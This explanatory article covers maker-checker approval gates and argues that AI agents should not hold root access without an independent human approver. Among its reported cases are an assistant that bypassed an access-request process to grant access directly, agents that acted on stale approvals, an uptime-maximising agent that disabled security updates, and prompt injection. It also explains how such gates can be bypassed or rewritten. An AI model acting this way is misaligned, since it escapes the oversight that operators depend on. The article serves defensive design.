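# Maker-checker approval for high-privilege actions, and whether AI agents should hold root access without a human approver

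## What is maker-checker approval, and what is root access?

Maker-checker approval, also called the four-eyes principle, is a control in which one party prepares an action and a different party must approve it before it takes effect. Banks rely on it for payments. Suppose a clerk enters a transfer of €40,000 to a supplier. The payment system stores the transfer but does not send the money yet. A second clerk logs in under her own name, compares the transfer with the invoice, and either releases it or sends it back. The system does not let the first clerk release the transfer himself, even if the payment is urgent.

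The same pattern works on a server. Suppose an administrator wants to delete a customer database that he believes nobody uses any more. Under maker-checker, he files a request with the database's name and his reason, instead of typing the deletion command straight into the server. A colleague checks whether any program still writes to that database, then approves or refuses the request. The command runs only if she approves.

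The maker is the person or program that prepares and requests the action. The checker, or approver, is the separate party whose consent the action needs. An approval gate, which is software outside the maker's control, holds the action until the checker decides. An "Are you sure?" prompt is not maker-checker approval, because the person who requested the action also answers the prompt. Reviewing a log afterward does not qualify either, because it comes too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

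### Root access and AI agents

Linux and other Unix-like systems, which run most of the world's servers, have a special account named root. When an ordinary account tries to read a file or stop a program, the operating system first checks its permissions, but it skips nearly all of these checks for root. Someone with root access can read or delete any file, change any password, install any program, and turn off the logging that would record these actions. The term root access also covers the equivalent in cloud accounts, where one administrator's login may be enough to delete hundreds of servers and their backups.

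A high-privilege action is any action that needs administrative power of this kind. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalogue of safeguards for federal computer systems, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Its examples of privileged functions include creating system accounts, managing encryption keys, and disabling or altering security controls. The last example is directly relevant to maker-checker approval because a person with root access to the machine that runs an approval gate can rewrite the gate.

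Many administrators have standing access, meaning they hold the privilege even when they are not using it. The alternative is to grant it for a single task and then withdraw it. An administrator with standing root access can bypass an approval step whenever waiting is inconvenient. On Linux, the sudo tool lets an authorized user run a single command as root, usually after typing a password. The password is normally the user's own, so it confirms who is asking, but nobody else reviews the command before it runs.

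An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and calling other software. A user types a goal, such as freeing up disk space on a server. The model writes a command, a program wrapped around the model runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, repeating until the task ends. Each command runs with the permissions of the account it runs under. Kovalsky, who works for Netskope, a security vendor that sells products in this area, notes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that an agent typically logs in once and then acts on its own for the rest of the session, with credentials that stay valid throughout. If the account is root, the agent has standing root access for the whole session.

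### Where the rule comes from

Maker-checker approval is a form of separation of duties, the principle that no single party controls every step of a sensitive task. Bookkeepers used this principle long before there were computers. A cashier who both receives money and keeps the ledger can steal some of the money and falsify the ledger to match. Accountants therefore have different people authorise a transaction, hold the asset, record the transaction, and reconcile the records with what is in the safe. Simple examples are a cheque that needs two signatures and a bank vault whose combination is split between two employees so that neither knows all of it.

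The best-known relative of maker-checker approval is the procedure for launching nuclear weapons. When an American Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, two officers compare its code with a sealed one kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn two launch keys simultaneously, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch centre must also verify the order and turn its keys. Strictly, this is two-person approval rather than maker-checker, because two humans must agree but neither of them prepared the order. Air Force policy also requires each of the two to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. The officers check whether the order is genuine but not whether it is sane, a gap critics have pointed out for decades, and the president can give the order without anyone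 else's approval.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their eight design principles for secure systems was "separation of privilege". They argued that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because separate parties can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the protected information. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear launches, and they credited Roger Needham with recognizing in 1973 that the principle was relevant to computers.

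That text lists accident first, ahead of deception, so the principle covered honest error as well as crime from the beginning. The key-holders could be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so a checker did not have to be human. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Saltzer and Schroeder defined something close to a human approval step. They called it a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, meant to create "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". They recommended two keys "where feasible" and offered the eight principles as warnings, without claiming that a good design must obey every one.

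Twelve years later David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned the bookkeepers' practice into a formal model. Security research had concentrated on the military problem of keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that a business worries more about integrity, meaning that nobody, employees included, should be able to falsify the books. Their model has two main parts:

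- Users may change important data only through approved programs that keep the records consistent, so that a debit never goes in without its matching credit. Clark and Wilson called such a change a well-formed transaction.
- The system stores which user may run which program on which data, and managers assign those permissions so that no one person can take a purchase all the way from order to payment. In addition, whoever certifies that a program is correct may not run it.

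Clark and Wilson's paper soon led to a workshop, held at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987 and recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, was one of the sponsors.

Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. They found that it enforced a sensible form of separation of duty but met neither the US government's criteria for secure computers nor Clark and Wilson's rules. They were interested in what they called dynamic separation of duty. A static rule permanently assigns some clerks to enter payments and others to release them. A dynamic rule lets the same clerk do both, provided that she never releases a payment she entered. Most small teams of administrators need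 the dynamic kind because they have too few people for two permanent groups. Under a dynamic rule, whether someone can be the checker depends on whether she started that particular action, not on her job title.

### Fraud and mistakes

NIST's catalogue treats separation of duties (AC-5) and dual authorization (AC-3(2)) as distinct controls. Under separation of duties, an organisation decides in advance which duties need different people and sets access rights to match. For example, staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit logs. Dual authorization instead applies to individual actions, requiring two authorised people to approve a privileged command before it runs. Maker-checker is closer to dual authorization, though it depends on separation of duties to keep the maker and checker roles apart.

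NIST justifies separation of duties as a way to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion", and dual authorization as a way to reduce insider threats. NIST's version of dual authorization for system changes (CM-5(4)) also addresses mistakes, because it requires both people to have the skill to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved.

Deliberate sabotage and accidents call for different safeguards. Suppose the administrator with the old database deletes databases as part of his job. Separation of duties can keep him from erasing the audit log afterwards, which makes sabotage harder to hide. It doesn't keep him from deleting the wrong database by accident, because he is allowed to delete databases. A colleague who has to read the command first might stop him.

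The checker also needs different qualities to prevent fraud than to catch mistakes. To prevent fraud, she has to be independent, because even an expert offers no protection if she colludes with the maker. NIST suggests rotating the role among several people for this reason. To catch a mistake, she has to understand the command and actually read it, and it hardly matters whether she and the maker are friends. Experiments and field data are needed to establish how often real checkers catch errors.

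NIST leaves a blank in the text of the control for each organisation to list the commands that need a second approval. Its main caution is that organisations should consider the risk of requiring that approval when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response. A separate control provides for an audited override of the normal restrictions. This is one form of emergency access, or break-glass access, in which someone skips approval in a crisis and others review the record afterwards.

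### Who checks an agent?

All these rules assume it is obvious who the two parties are. This is less obvious with AI agents, so three arrangements need separate names.

In the traditional arrangement, the maker and the checker are both people. Each has their own account and is responsible for what they do, and the checker can ask the maker in person what a command is for.

In the arrangement most people encounter first, usually in a coding tool, the agent is the maker and the user who started it is the checker. The agent proposes a command, and the user reads it in the same window and presses a key to allow it.

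When an AI agent is the maker and an independent human is the checker, the checker is someone who did not launch the agent and has no stake in finishing its task. The checker approves from a separate account, through a system the agent cannot operate.

Neither arrangement with an agent as maker clearly satisfies NIST's definition of dual authorization, which requires two authorised "individuals". On a plain reading, an agent and one person count as only one individual. If an organisation that now requires two people for a dangerous command made an agent the maker, it would need a second human approver to keep two people involved. NIST may settle the point through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, which federal agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026. NIST plans guidelines for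 single agents and for groups of agents, but as of October 2026 it had released a draft outline only for predictive AI.

The user who launched the agent is the weaker checker, and much weaker when the agent works with that user's own credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity that receives authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". An agent that runs under its user's login is the same principal as the user, so the server cannot distinguish a deletion command the user typed from one the agent generated. It therefore cannot enforce the rule that maker and checker must differ, just as it could not if two bank clerks shared a password. Only the software around the agent requires the user's permission. If that software has a bug, or if the agent finds another way to send the command, the server will carry it out.

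In *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the Japanese technology site @IT reported the main warnings from an August 2026 NIST blog post on AI agents. When users hand their credentials to an agent, it becomes hard to establish who performed an operation. For financial transactions or medical records, this is a legal problem as well as a technical one. An agent that runs on a user's computer with all the rights of the user's account can easily end up impersonating the user across a wide range of operations.

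The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and the project published ten design tenets in October 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards do not yet fully meet every tenet. American and allied security agencies also recommended a distinct identity for each agent in guidance published in May 2026, Enterprise Security Tech reported. One scenario in that guidance is a compromised agent with excessive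 permissions that approves payments while its activity looks legitimate in the audit logs.

Giving the agent a separate identity fixes part of the problem. The server can then refuse a deletion from the agent's account until the user approves it from his own, and the log will show both names. This makes the user a check on the agent's errors, but not on his own. If he wrongly believes that nobody uses the old database and tells the agent to delete it, the agent may prepare the correct command, and he will approve it because it does what he asked. An independent colleague has a reason to ask whether anything still writes to that database.

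## How does an approval gate for a privileged action work?

Suppose a shop keeps its records in a production database, the live one its website depends on. An engineer asks an AI agent to reduce the storage bill. The agent finds a 400-gigabyte table named orders_2019 and decides that the company could delete it. With root access, the agent could delete the table within seconds using a one-line command. An approval gate puts several steps between the agent's decision and the deletion, and the agent performs only the first.

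### One request from start to finish

The agent's account can read the production database but cannot change it, so the agent has to file a request. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on programming such gates, starts from the difference between a goal and an exact action. An agent that receives the goal "fix grades and notify everyone", along with production credentials, works out whom to notify and what to change while it is already changing things. The lecture's alternative is for the agent to write down the complete action first. For the old table, the result might look like this:

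```
operation:     delete table
database:      shop-production
table:         orders_2019 (internal ID 48213)
size:          400 GB, 61 million rows
requested by:  storage-agent, for user j.meier
reason:        reduce storage costs
must be true:  no writes in the last 90 days
               backup 7731 exists
```

The internal ID is there because names can be reassigned. If someone names another table orders_2019 tomorrow, the ID will still point to the original table. The last two lines are preconditions, meaning facts the decision depends on.

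Before any person sees the request, software checks that it is complete, that the table exists, and that this agent may request deletions. The policy then produces one of three results. "Allow" runs the action immediately, "deny" refuses it without asking anyone, and "ask" holds it for a checker. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes "ask" as a "maybe" that relieves pressure on a system. Without it, an administrator who needs to delete one table a year would need permanent permission to delete tables. In the scheme from UT Austin, reading a log runs automatically, sending an email or deploying software needs a human to approve that exact action, and deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. The shop in this example requires only one approver for a deletion.

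The gate now shows the request to the checker, a database engineer who did not launch the agent. In a similar gate offered by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, approvers see who is asking, the operation, the account and region, the time, and the requester's comments, according to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*. In Google Workspace, Google's office suite, approvers can also see whom a settings change affects and the configuration before and after it (Google, 2024). If the gate showed only the agent's own summary, such as "removing an unused table", the checker would be approving a description that might not match the actual deletion. The gate should therefore build the page from the stored request and its own check of the database, although this helps only if the checker reads the page.

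When the checker approves a request, the gate stores a record of her decision. In the lecture's version, the record holds her authenticated identity, the time, an expiry time 15 minutes later, a random number that the gate will accept only once, and a hash of the request. A hash is a short string computed from a longer text. Changing a single character of the request produces a different hash, so the gate can later detect any alteration.

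The gate then gives a separate program, the executor, a temporary credential that permits only this deletion. The executor recomputes the hash, confirms that the approval is still valid, checks that nobody has written to the table and that the backup still exists, and then deletes the table. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes a similar arrangement in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. In his design, the agent never sees the powerful credential, and the executor takes the details of the action from the stored record, not from the agent.

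The last step is to log the action. UT Austin recommends a receipt that links the request, the approver's identity, the rechecked preconditions and the observed result. The gate should get that result from the database itself, because the agent's own account is not evidence. For the shop, a good receipt would show that table 48213 is gone and that the neighbouring tables still exist.

### What makes the approval mean something

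The agent and the checker need separate identities, so that no single party's error or bad intent is enough to cause harm. Google gives this reason for an internal control on the software it runs, which limits what one employee can do alone, whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account, or received access by accident. GitHub applies the same idea to its coding agent, Copilot, which submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the main code. GitHub in effect treats Copilot and the user who gave it the task as one maker. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that user's approval does not count toward the number the repository requires, and another reviewer has to approve.

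The agent must also have no way of approving its own request. Vuppala's team tested an assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, although nobody had told it to. In Biometric Update, Vuppala recommends that the application refuse such a change from the agent's account regardless of what prompted it, and that risky approvals require something the agent cannot supply, such as a fingerprint.

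Commercial approval gates include versions of this rule. According to *Multi-party Approval*, from the cloud database company Snowflake, accounts meant for programs cannot be approvers, and human approvers must log in with a second factor. AWS (2026) added a six-digit code that each approver receives by email and enters when voting. The code also stops the administrators who manage a company's logins from voting in an approver's name, but it gives less protection if the agent can read the approver's email.

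An approval should cover only the action that the checker saw. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from three AI agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the software went on to do, even though nothing had changed since it was given. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it changed, for example when the approved script was rewritten. Snowflake ties the approval to the text of the statement. After the approvers agree, the requester has to resubmit the statement, and the database runs it only if it matches exactly.

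Each approval must work only once, because a command with identical text can have a different effect the second time. Suppose a checker approves "delete the oldest backup", but the connection drops and the agent tries again because it cannot tell whether the command succeeded. If the first run succeeded, the second deletes a different backup. A single-use number prevents this by letting the gate refuse any approval it has already used. In Vuppala's design, an identical retry returns the original request's tracking number, so a network fault does not create a second request.

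Expiry limits how stale a decision can get, and the limits vary widely across deployed systems. The lecture's example allows 15 minutes. AWS allows 24 hours from the request. In Snowflake, a request stays open for three days by default, and after approval the requester has three more days to run the command, so it could run almost six days after the request. Longer windows accommodate approvers who aren't immediately available, but they also leave more time for circumstances to change.

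For that reason the executor has to check the preconditions again just before it acts. If the shop's accountants start using orders_2019 ten minutes after the checker approves, her decision no longer fits the facts. The executor should then stop, report what changed and prepare a new request. Santos-Grueiro shows that this check is easy to get subtly wrong. Adapted to the shop, his example runs as follows:

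1. A checker approves the deletion when the table is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the table, which becomes version 8.
3. A second checker approves the deletion of version 8, then withdraws her approval.

No valid approval now covers the table, because the first is out of date and the second has been withdrawn. But a carelessly designed gate might check separately whether any approval is still live and whether any approval names the current version. The first approval passes one test and the second passes the other, so the deletion goes ahead. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires at least one approval to pass every test on its own. He used a computer to check a proof that this rule excludes such mixtures, provided the record-keeping is honest.

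The recheck and the deletion also have to happen as one indivisible step, or the approval could lapse between them. When one service records approvals and another holds the data, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact action, which is the temporary credential in the shop's example. The database uses up the reservation as it makes the change. The extra checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, a trivial delay compared with waiting for a person.

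Santos-Grueiro tested whether five models would check their own authorisation on 18 tasks, with the rule stated in the prompt. When an approval changed and the agent received no notice, all five usually acted without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these errors in three of the models and fewer in the other two. These results are a good reason to put the final check in the component that holds the data.

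The last property is that the gate treats no response from an approver as a rejection, as AWS does. Otherwise, requests would go through whenever the checker was on holiday, and the gate would be weakest at night and at weekends, when fewer people are around to notice a mistake. The drawback is that legitimate work sometimes stops because nobody answered.

### Approval by m of n people

Requiring two particular people makes this problem worse, because either one's absence can delay the work. Many gates therefore name a group of n approvers and require any m of them to agree. AWS requires at least three people in a group and at least two approvals, and its *Create an approval team* recommends a threshold below the group's size. In one AWS example, a request with five approvers and a threshold of three runs as soon as the third approval arrives.

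This example shows how to calculate the effect of m and n. Suppose each approver has an 80% chance of answering in time and wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests. These numbers are invented, and approvers are assumed to act independently. If each of n people does something with probability p, the chance that at least m of them do it is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) for every k from m to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

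| Rule | Chance that enough approvers answer in time | Chance that a harmful request passes if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 90% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |

Adding a third approver to a pair, while still requiring only two approvals, makes delays much rarer but nearly triples the share of harmful requests that pass, because any of three pairs could both be wrong. Requiring three of five reduces both delays and harmful approvals, but it interrupts more people. In Snowflake, a single rejection ends the request, so under a two-of-three rule a harmful request passes only if the first two voters are both wrong, which brings the share that pass back to 1%. One mistaken or overcautious approver can then block a legitimate change, but the requester can ask again.

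The independence assumption is optimistic. Colleagues share habits and beliefs about the system, and someone who knows that two others must also approve may check less carefully. Barrett and colleagues also warn that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over the desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or auditing a share of approvals independently. They advise anyone building such a system to make sure first that people can say no. Although an agent has no rank, an approver may feel the same pressure if a senior person launched it.

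Groups also lose active members as people change jobs or stop reading the emails. AWS labels an approver inactive after two or more sessions without a response. It also lets companies send test requests to find out who still answers, and AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends doing this every 90 days.

### Emergency access

Emergency access, with its review afterwards, exists for two cases. The first is a problem too urgent to wait for approval. If the shop's website is down because a runaway program is filling the database, the engineer on duty may need to act before anyone else wakes up. The second is a failure of the gate itself, for instance if a bad update makes it refuse every request.

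Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting this route to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use, and testing it regularly so that it works when needed. For one kind of network failure, Google allows it only from particular rooms with extra physical security. The engineer's own team usually does the later review, for example at a weekly meeting about the last on-call shift. Teammates have the context to notice when a colleague keeps opening something the job does not require. If the same emergency step turns up week after week, the team probably needs a safer everyday tool for that task.

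The review is seriously limited because emergency access often opens a session in which the engineer can type anything, whereas an ordinary approval names one action. A log entry for the start of a session does not record what the engineer did in it, and Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. They also warn that without a strong culture of auditing, reviewers approve sessions without properly checking them and emergency access becomes routine.

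Companies differ in how much they involve a second party in emergencies. Monzo (2023), a British bank, wanted two engineers to be able to raise their privileges together for a short time without waiting for formal approval. Infisical, which makes software for managing passwords and access, lets designated users approve their own requests if they give a written reason. Snowflake requires customers to open a ticket with its support staff, which protects against a hasty employee but makes the speed of the rescue depend on Snowflake. In any of these designs, an agent's account should not be allowed to use the emergency route, because the agent could then bypass the approval gate.

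### Gates on servers and cloud accounts

In a case study from the same book, Google describes the Tool Proxy, a program that sits between engineers and servers. An engineer who wants to stop a running job sends the command to the proxy instead of the server. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group, waits for someone in a separate group of lead administrators to approve, runs the command, and returns the output. It logs every request and check. Except in emergencies, engineers cannot bypass the proxy because the servers reject direct connections.

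The Tool Proxy is part of Google's Zero Touch Prod project, under which every change to the company's live systems must come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through audited emergency access. Google estimates that the project could have prevented or made less severe about 13% of the outages the company examined. That estimate covers the whole project, and human approval is only one part of it.

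Google also lists the proxy's risks. The proxy is a single point of failure, so the company runs several copies. Its access rules can contain mistakes. Someone who took it over would gain considerable power, so it does not run commands under a privileged identity of its own. Barrett and colleagues add that in any multi-party approval system, if maker and checker use the same kind of company computer, one fault in those computers can undermine both. For very risky operations, they suggest that the requesting engineer also confirm the request on a separately secured phone. This protects against compromised computers but not against a dishonest engineer, so they recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

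The AWS gate is built into the cloud service. When a requester who already has permission for a protected operation tries to perform it, AWS holds it as pending and emails the approvers. If enough of them agree within 24 hours, AWS performs the operation automatically under the requester's permissions, provided the requester still has them. The gate therefore adds to the ordinary permission system. According to AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?*, it covers only a predefined list of operations in AWS Backup and AWS Payment Cryptography, which does not include deleting a database. AWS (2026) added Payment Cryptography in April 2026, for importing the root certificates that other payment keys depend on.

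Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) gives a longer list, with three groups of operations that include disabling multi-factor login, granting administrative roles and changing network rules. Deleting a table is not on this list either, but shortening the period during which Snowflake keeps deleted data recoverable does need approval. The AWS gate can control who gets access to a protected backup vault when something goes wrong with the main account. Neither product would stop the shop's agent from deleting orders_2019, but both can protect some of what the shop would need to undo the mistake. To prevent the deletion itself, the shop would have to build its own gate or deny the agent's account permission to delete.

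### Gates on code

Many companies change their servers and databases by changing code. To delete a database, for example, an engineer or an agent writes the deletion into a file and opens a pull request. Once a reviewer approves the request and someone merges it, an automated pipeline deletes the database. The code review serves as the approval gate for the deletion.

GitHub offers this through branch protection, which lets a company require a set number of approving reviews before anyone merges a change into its main branch, or line of development. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, several of the properties described above are optional. A company can choose to cancel approvals when somebody alters the change after review, and to require that someone other than the last contributor approve the final version. If it chooses neither, a contributor can get approval for one version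 and add unreviewed lines before merging. Anyone with write permission can also dismiss a blocking review if the reviewer who asked for changes is unavailable.

SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software from tampering, is stricter. The highest of the four levels in its *Requirements for producing source* requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change in a protected branch. They must approve the final version, their approval applies only to that branch, and the system must show them clearly what the change would do. Trusted persons are human by definition. They can be the author and one reviewer, or two reviewers, so a change that an agent submits needs two human reviewers. GitHub's rule for Copilot guarantees only one if the repository requires only one approval.

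Under SLSA, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, which updates outdated software components. The definition requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. A language-model agent fits the intent of this definition poorly, because whoever writes its instructions shapes its output, although the wording mentions only identity and code.

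Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to use Copilot as a checker by counting its review as one of a pull request's required approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new changes cancel Copilot's approval just as they would a human's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. If a company turns on both features, one Copilot service could approve code that another wrote. To keep a person involved, the company would need to require at least one human reviewer.

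Even when the reviewers in a code review are human, they approve only the text of a change, and the pipeline may run it hours later, after the database has changed. Unless someone adds a check of the preconditions to the pipeline, it won't detect that the accountants have started using the table. Code review also doesn't stop an agent or engineer who has the database password from bypassing the repository.

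### Who can switch the gate off?

A gate offers little protection if the person it restrains can remove it, so AWS and Snowflake require approval for changes to the gate itself. At AWS, an administrator needs an active approval group's consent to change the group, its threshold or its members, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*. Every Snowflake policy must include a rule that requires approval for changes to the approval system. By default, however, Snowflake counts the requester's own vote if the requester is also an approver, so the default threshold of two approvals requires only one other person to agree. If a company lowers the threshold to one, the requester can approve alone, so Snowflake advises at least two approvals for every rule.

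Google Workspace's multi-party approval is off until an administrator turns it on, and it works only for customers with at least two top-level administrators. Google (2025) also introduced a stricter option that requires approvers to have the authority to perform the action. Agents usually work through programming interfaces instead of the settings pages that people use. According to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, separate approvals protect changes made through those interfaces, so a company that requires approval only on the settings pages may still let an agent make changes without it.

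On GitHub, branch protection does not apply to repository administrators unless the company ticks a separate box to include them. If nobody has ticked it, an agent with an administrator's credentials can merge its own change without review.

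## Why is it argued that an AI agent should never hold root access alone?

The argument against giving an AI agent root access without a human approver has five premises:

1. Root access includes the power to remove the other safeguards, such as logs, backups, permissions and the approval gate itself.
2. Some actions are irreversible, and an agent can complete them before anyone can step in.
3. An agent can make a mistake, or follow an attacker's instructions, while it holds valid credentials.
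4. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a request, not an enforced limit.
5. A named person should answer for the action.

The conclusion is that a separate person should have to approve each high-privilege action before it takes effect. The premises differ in strength, and not all of them lead to that remedy. The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that the approver would notice a bad request.

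Six government agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States came close to this position in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which recommends never granting agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The guidance does not mention root accounts, but its advice covers them because root access is unrestricted almost by definition.

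### Root access can remove the other safeguards

The agencies illustrate this danger with a hypothetical case. A company gives an agent broad write access to its computers so the agent can install security patches. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the company loses records that investigators might have needed.

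The premise is true of the machine on which the agent has root, but it is weaker when the safeguards are on other systems. If a server sends each log entry to a second machine immediately, someone with root on the first can stop new entries but cannot erase the copies already sent. A backup in an account with different credentials also survives. The premise is much stronger for a cloud account, where one administrator's login may control the servers, the backups and the log storage. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot write to logs, prohibiting them from changing their own privileges, and holding any request to delete audit records until a human approves it.

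It is difficult to add an approver while leaving the agent its root access. An agent with root on the machine that runs the approval gate could rewrite the gate, so the gate has to run elsewhere and a separate executor has to hold the powerful credential. The agent then no longer really has root access and can only request particular root actions.

### Some actions are irreversible, and agents are fast

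Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents act too quickly for oversight mechanisms to reliably stop an unauthorised action in real time. An engineer who needs 30 seconds to understand a command in a live log cannot stop a deletion that takes two seconds. An approval gate avoids this problem because a human decides before the agent acts.

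IMDA lists payments, messages and permanent deletions as examples of irreversible actions, and adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a contract. Irreversible actions can also have small stakes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the change.

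However, many root actions are easy to reverse, such as restarting a service or installing a program. The premise therefore supports requiring approval for only some of them. Dayos, a business automation company that contributed a case study to IMDA's framework, made a similar distinction in its own IT support. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

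| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections, correcting data mappings | Propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission changes | Nothing |

Dayos does not let the agent do work in the most dangerous tier, even with approval. The case study reports the money saved but no error rates, so it does not show whether the company chose well. Password resets seem out of place in the lowest tier, because an attacker who obtains a reset for someone else's account can do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it.

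Scoring actions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. The data is recoverable if an agent deletes either a table or its backup, but not if it deletes both. The agencies warn that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated, which is another reason for a gate to recheck the facts just before each step.

### An agent with valid credentials can err or be misled

A server checks which account sent a command and what that account may do, but not why the command was sent. An agent that misunderstands its task can therefore still run any command its account permits. The agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime. It disables security updates because they require a reboot, and so achieves its goal in a way its owner would never have accepted.

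Attackers can exploit the same gap through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them. For example, a phishing email might cause an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The agencies also describe the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged user gets a trusted agent to do something the user could not do directly. In both cases the log records an authorised account performing a permitted action, so the attack may take longer to detect.

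Human administrators have the same weaknesses. They mistype commands, misread requests and fall for phishing emails, yet many hold root access alone, so anyone who proposes a stricter rule for agents has to justify it.

One reason is that an agent may run so many commands that it causes more accidents than a human administrator, even if each command is less likely to be destructive. Suppose an administrator runs 20 privileged commands a day and one in 1,000 is destructive, while an agent runs 2,000 a day and one in 10,000 is destructive. The administrator would cause an accident about every 50 days and the agent about every five. Another reason is that a company may run many copies of one agent, and a single planted document could mislead all of them. Two administrators are less likely to fall for the same trick at the same time.

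Neither reason establishes that agents are worse administrators than people, because the agencies offer scenarios rather than error rates. The comparison with humans shows that the premise applies to people too, so it also supports requiring a second approver for a human administrator's most dangerous commands. Google already requires one through its Tool Proxy for some of its engineers' work.

### Would narrow permissions be enough?

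A stronger objection is that the agent should not have such broad access at all. An agent that can only read a database cannot delete anything, so nobody needs to approve its deletions. The agencies, NIST and IMDA all recommend giving agents the minimum access a task requires. IMDA prefers blocking a tool to instructing an agent not to use it.

Narrow permissions can replace approval of each action in some high-stakes work. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so nobody has to approve each payment.

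This works because a payroll run is predictable. In their concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues asked commenters how to set minimum access for an agent whose necessary actions may not be fully predictable at deployment, but offered no answer. An agent investigating an outage may need to inspect a network setting in one case and stop a program in another, so its owner is tempted to grant both permissions permanently.

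IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that users should not give agents more access than they have themselves. This limit is sensible for most employees, but it provides no protection when the user is an administrator with root access.

Permissions may also fail to limit an agent's access. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. An approval gate may not stop this either, since an agent with a stolen administrator password can bypass it. The remedy is to remove old credentials and fix the vulnerabilities.

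The objection holds for most everyday actions, but not when the dangerous action is the task itself. An agent whose job is to delete unused tables needs permission to delete tables. The database can restrict the agent to certain tables but cannot determine whether the accountants still need one of them. An approver adds that check, provided she knows or finds out whether the table is needed.

### A prompt is a request

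When a company writes "never delete anything without asking" in an agent's prompt, the instruction reaches the model as text, alongside the user's request and any files the agent has read. The model may follow it nearly every time, but if nothing outside the model checks its commands, a single lapse is enough for a deletion to run. If the agent lacks permission to delete, however, the database rejects the command no matter what the model wrote.

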